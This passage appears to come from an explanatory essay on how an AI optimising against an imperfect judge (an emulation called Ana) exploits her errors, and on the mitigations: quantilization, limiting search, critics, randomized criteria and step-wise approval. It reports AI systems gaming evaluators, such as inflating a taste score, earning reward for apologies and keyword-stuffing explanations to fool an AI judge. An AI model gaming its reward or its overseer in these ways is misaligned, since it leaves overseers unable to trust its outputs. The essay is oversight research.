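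*MEND* (2026) describes an image generator scored by a program that predicts artistic taste. Training raised that score from 5.2 to 9.7, but the generator's scores on every other measure collapsed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

A faithful copy of an experienced judge would be much harder to please with an apology. But an AI searching for what she would approve might be far better at finding her weaknesses than these systems are at finding a reward model's.

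### Searching less

The overseer could have the AI choose from fewer options or use *quantilization*, which means picking at random from the options rated above some level instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The table shows the trade-off if Ana's errors follow the bell curve, except that she badly overrates one option in 100,000. The middle column leaves out those rare options.

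| How the AI chooses | Average real value | Chance of a badly overrated option |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated of a million | 4.4 | More than 99.99% |
| Best-rated of 1,000 | 2.9 | 1% |
| At random from the top 0.1% of a million | 3.0 | 1% |
| At random from the top 1% of a million | 2.4 | 0.1% |

Both methods give up much of the benefit of searching. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects such limits as too restrictive, because they apply to everything an AI plans, not only the harmful parts. Even a 0.1 per cent risk per decision adds up over thousands of decisions.

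Under quantilization, the earlier test results still limit the error rate, but less tightly. An AI that chooses at random from the top 1 per cent is at most 100 times as likely to pick any given option as one that chooses at random from the whole range. If 3,000 clean comparisons limit the rate of serious overrating to one in a thousand, the limit for the AI's choices is one in ten. The overseer would need 300,000 clean comparisons to bring that limit back to one in a thousand, which would take the judge about 25 working years at ten minutes each.

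This works only if the overseer has tested Ana on the same range of options. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted range would come from. The options in past government budgets might be suitable, but they would contain few new ideas. If the AI proposes the options, it may already have searched for ones that Ana overrates, and choosing randomly among those would not protect against this.

Armstrong suggested choosing among futures that depend on 25 real yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million combinations. He thought siren worlds were rare enough that this set probably wouldn't contain one, as long as none of the decisions involved activating an AI that was trying to impress the inspector. But if Ana badly overrated one future in 100,000, the set would contain about 335 such futures.

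The best number of options to search depends on how common good and dangerous options are. If one in 1,000 is good and one in a billion is a siren, a search through 10,000 will almost certainly find a good one and has only a one in 100,000 chance of including a siren. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) suggests that picking the top-rated answer may be good enough in some cases if one can choose the right number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues propose a way to find that number, but it requires examples of options' real values as well as their ratings. For policies, the closest substitute for real values might be the judge's own opinion after a month of study.

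Yu and colleagues tried subtracting points from unusual answers, because the reward model was more likely to be wrong about them. With 512 answers to the school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On the harder reasoning problems, which they hadn't used to train their program to recognise unusual answers, accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent as the search grew. An AI that used this method with Ana would also tend to reject good policies because they were new.

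### Giving the judge reasons as well as options

The AI could also explain each option's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives before Ana rates it, as in Christiano's later definition of "good". If this halved the spread of her errors to 0.25, the best-rated of a million options would be worth about 4.7 instead of 4.4. The explanations might also help her recognise the rare options that she would otherwise badly overrate.

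But an AI that writes the explanations can search for persuasive wording too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a small example. An AI judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the system trying to improve its scores learned to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them, which raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations. The judge had agreed with people on 80 per cent of the cases used to adjust it, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set.

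The overseer could have a separate system look for flaws in each option and show Ana both sides. That system would have to understand the options about as well as the AI that proposed them, and it shouldn't gain anything from her approval.

It may also help to keep changing the criteria the AI is judged by. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at each step of training, so that their model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5 when they left out about half. The overseer could similarly use emulations of several judges and pick one at random to rate each option, although the AI could still exploit any weakness they all had.

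The AI could also explain each plan one step at a time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which an AI gets approval for its next step and no reward for later results, so that training doesn't encourage elaborate schemes. Ana could supply the approval, but the AI might still find single steps that she overrates.

If the judge is still alive, the overseer can ask her about the top-scoring option before the AI acts. This takes only one question per search, no matter how many options the AI considered. If Ana gives a water project 34 points and the judge, who has read the same papers, gives it 1, the overseer has probably found a fault in the emulation. If they both give it 34, the project may be a great discovery, or the search may have found a weakness that Ana inherited from the judge.
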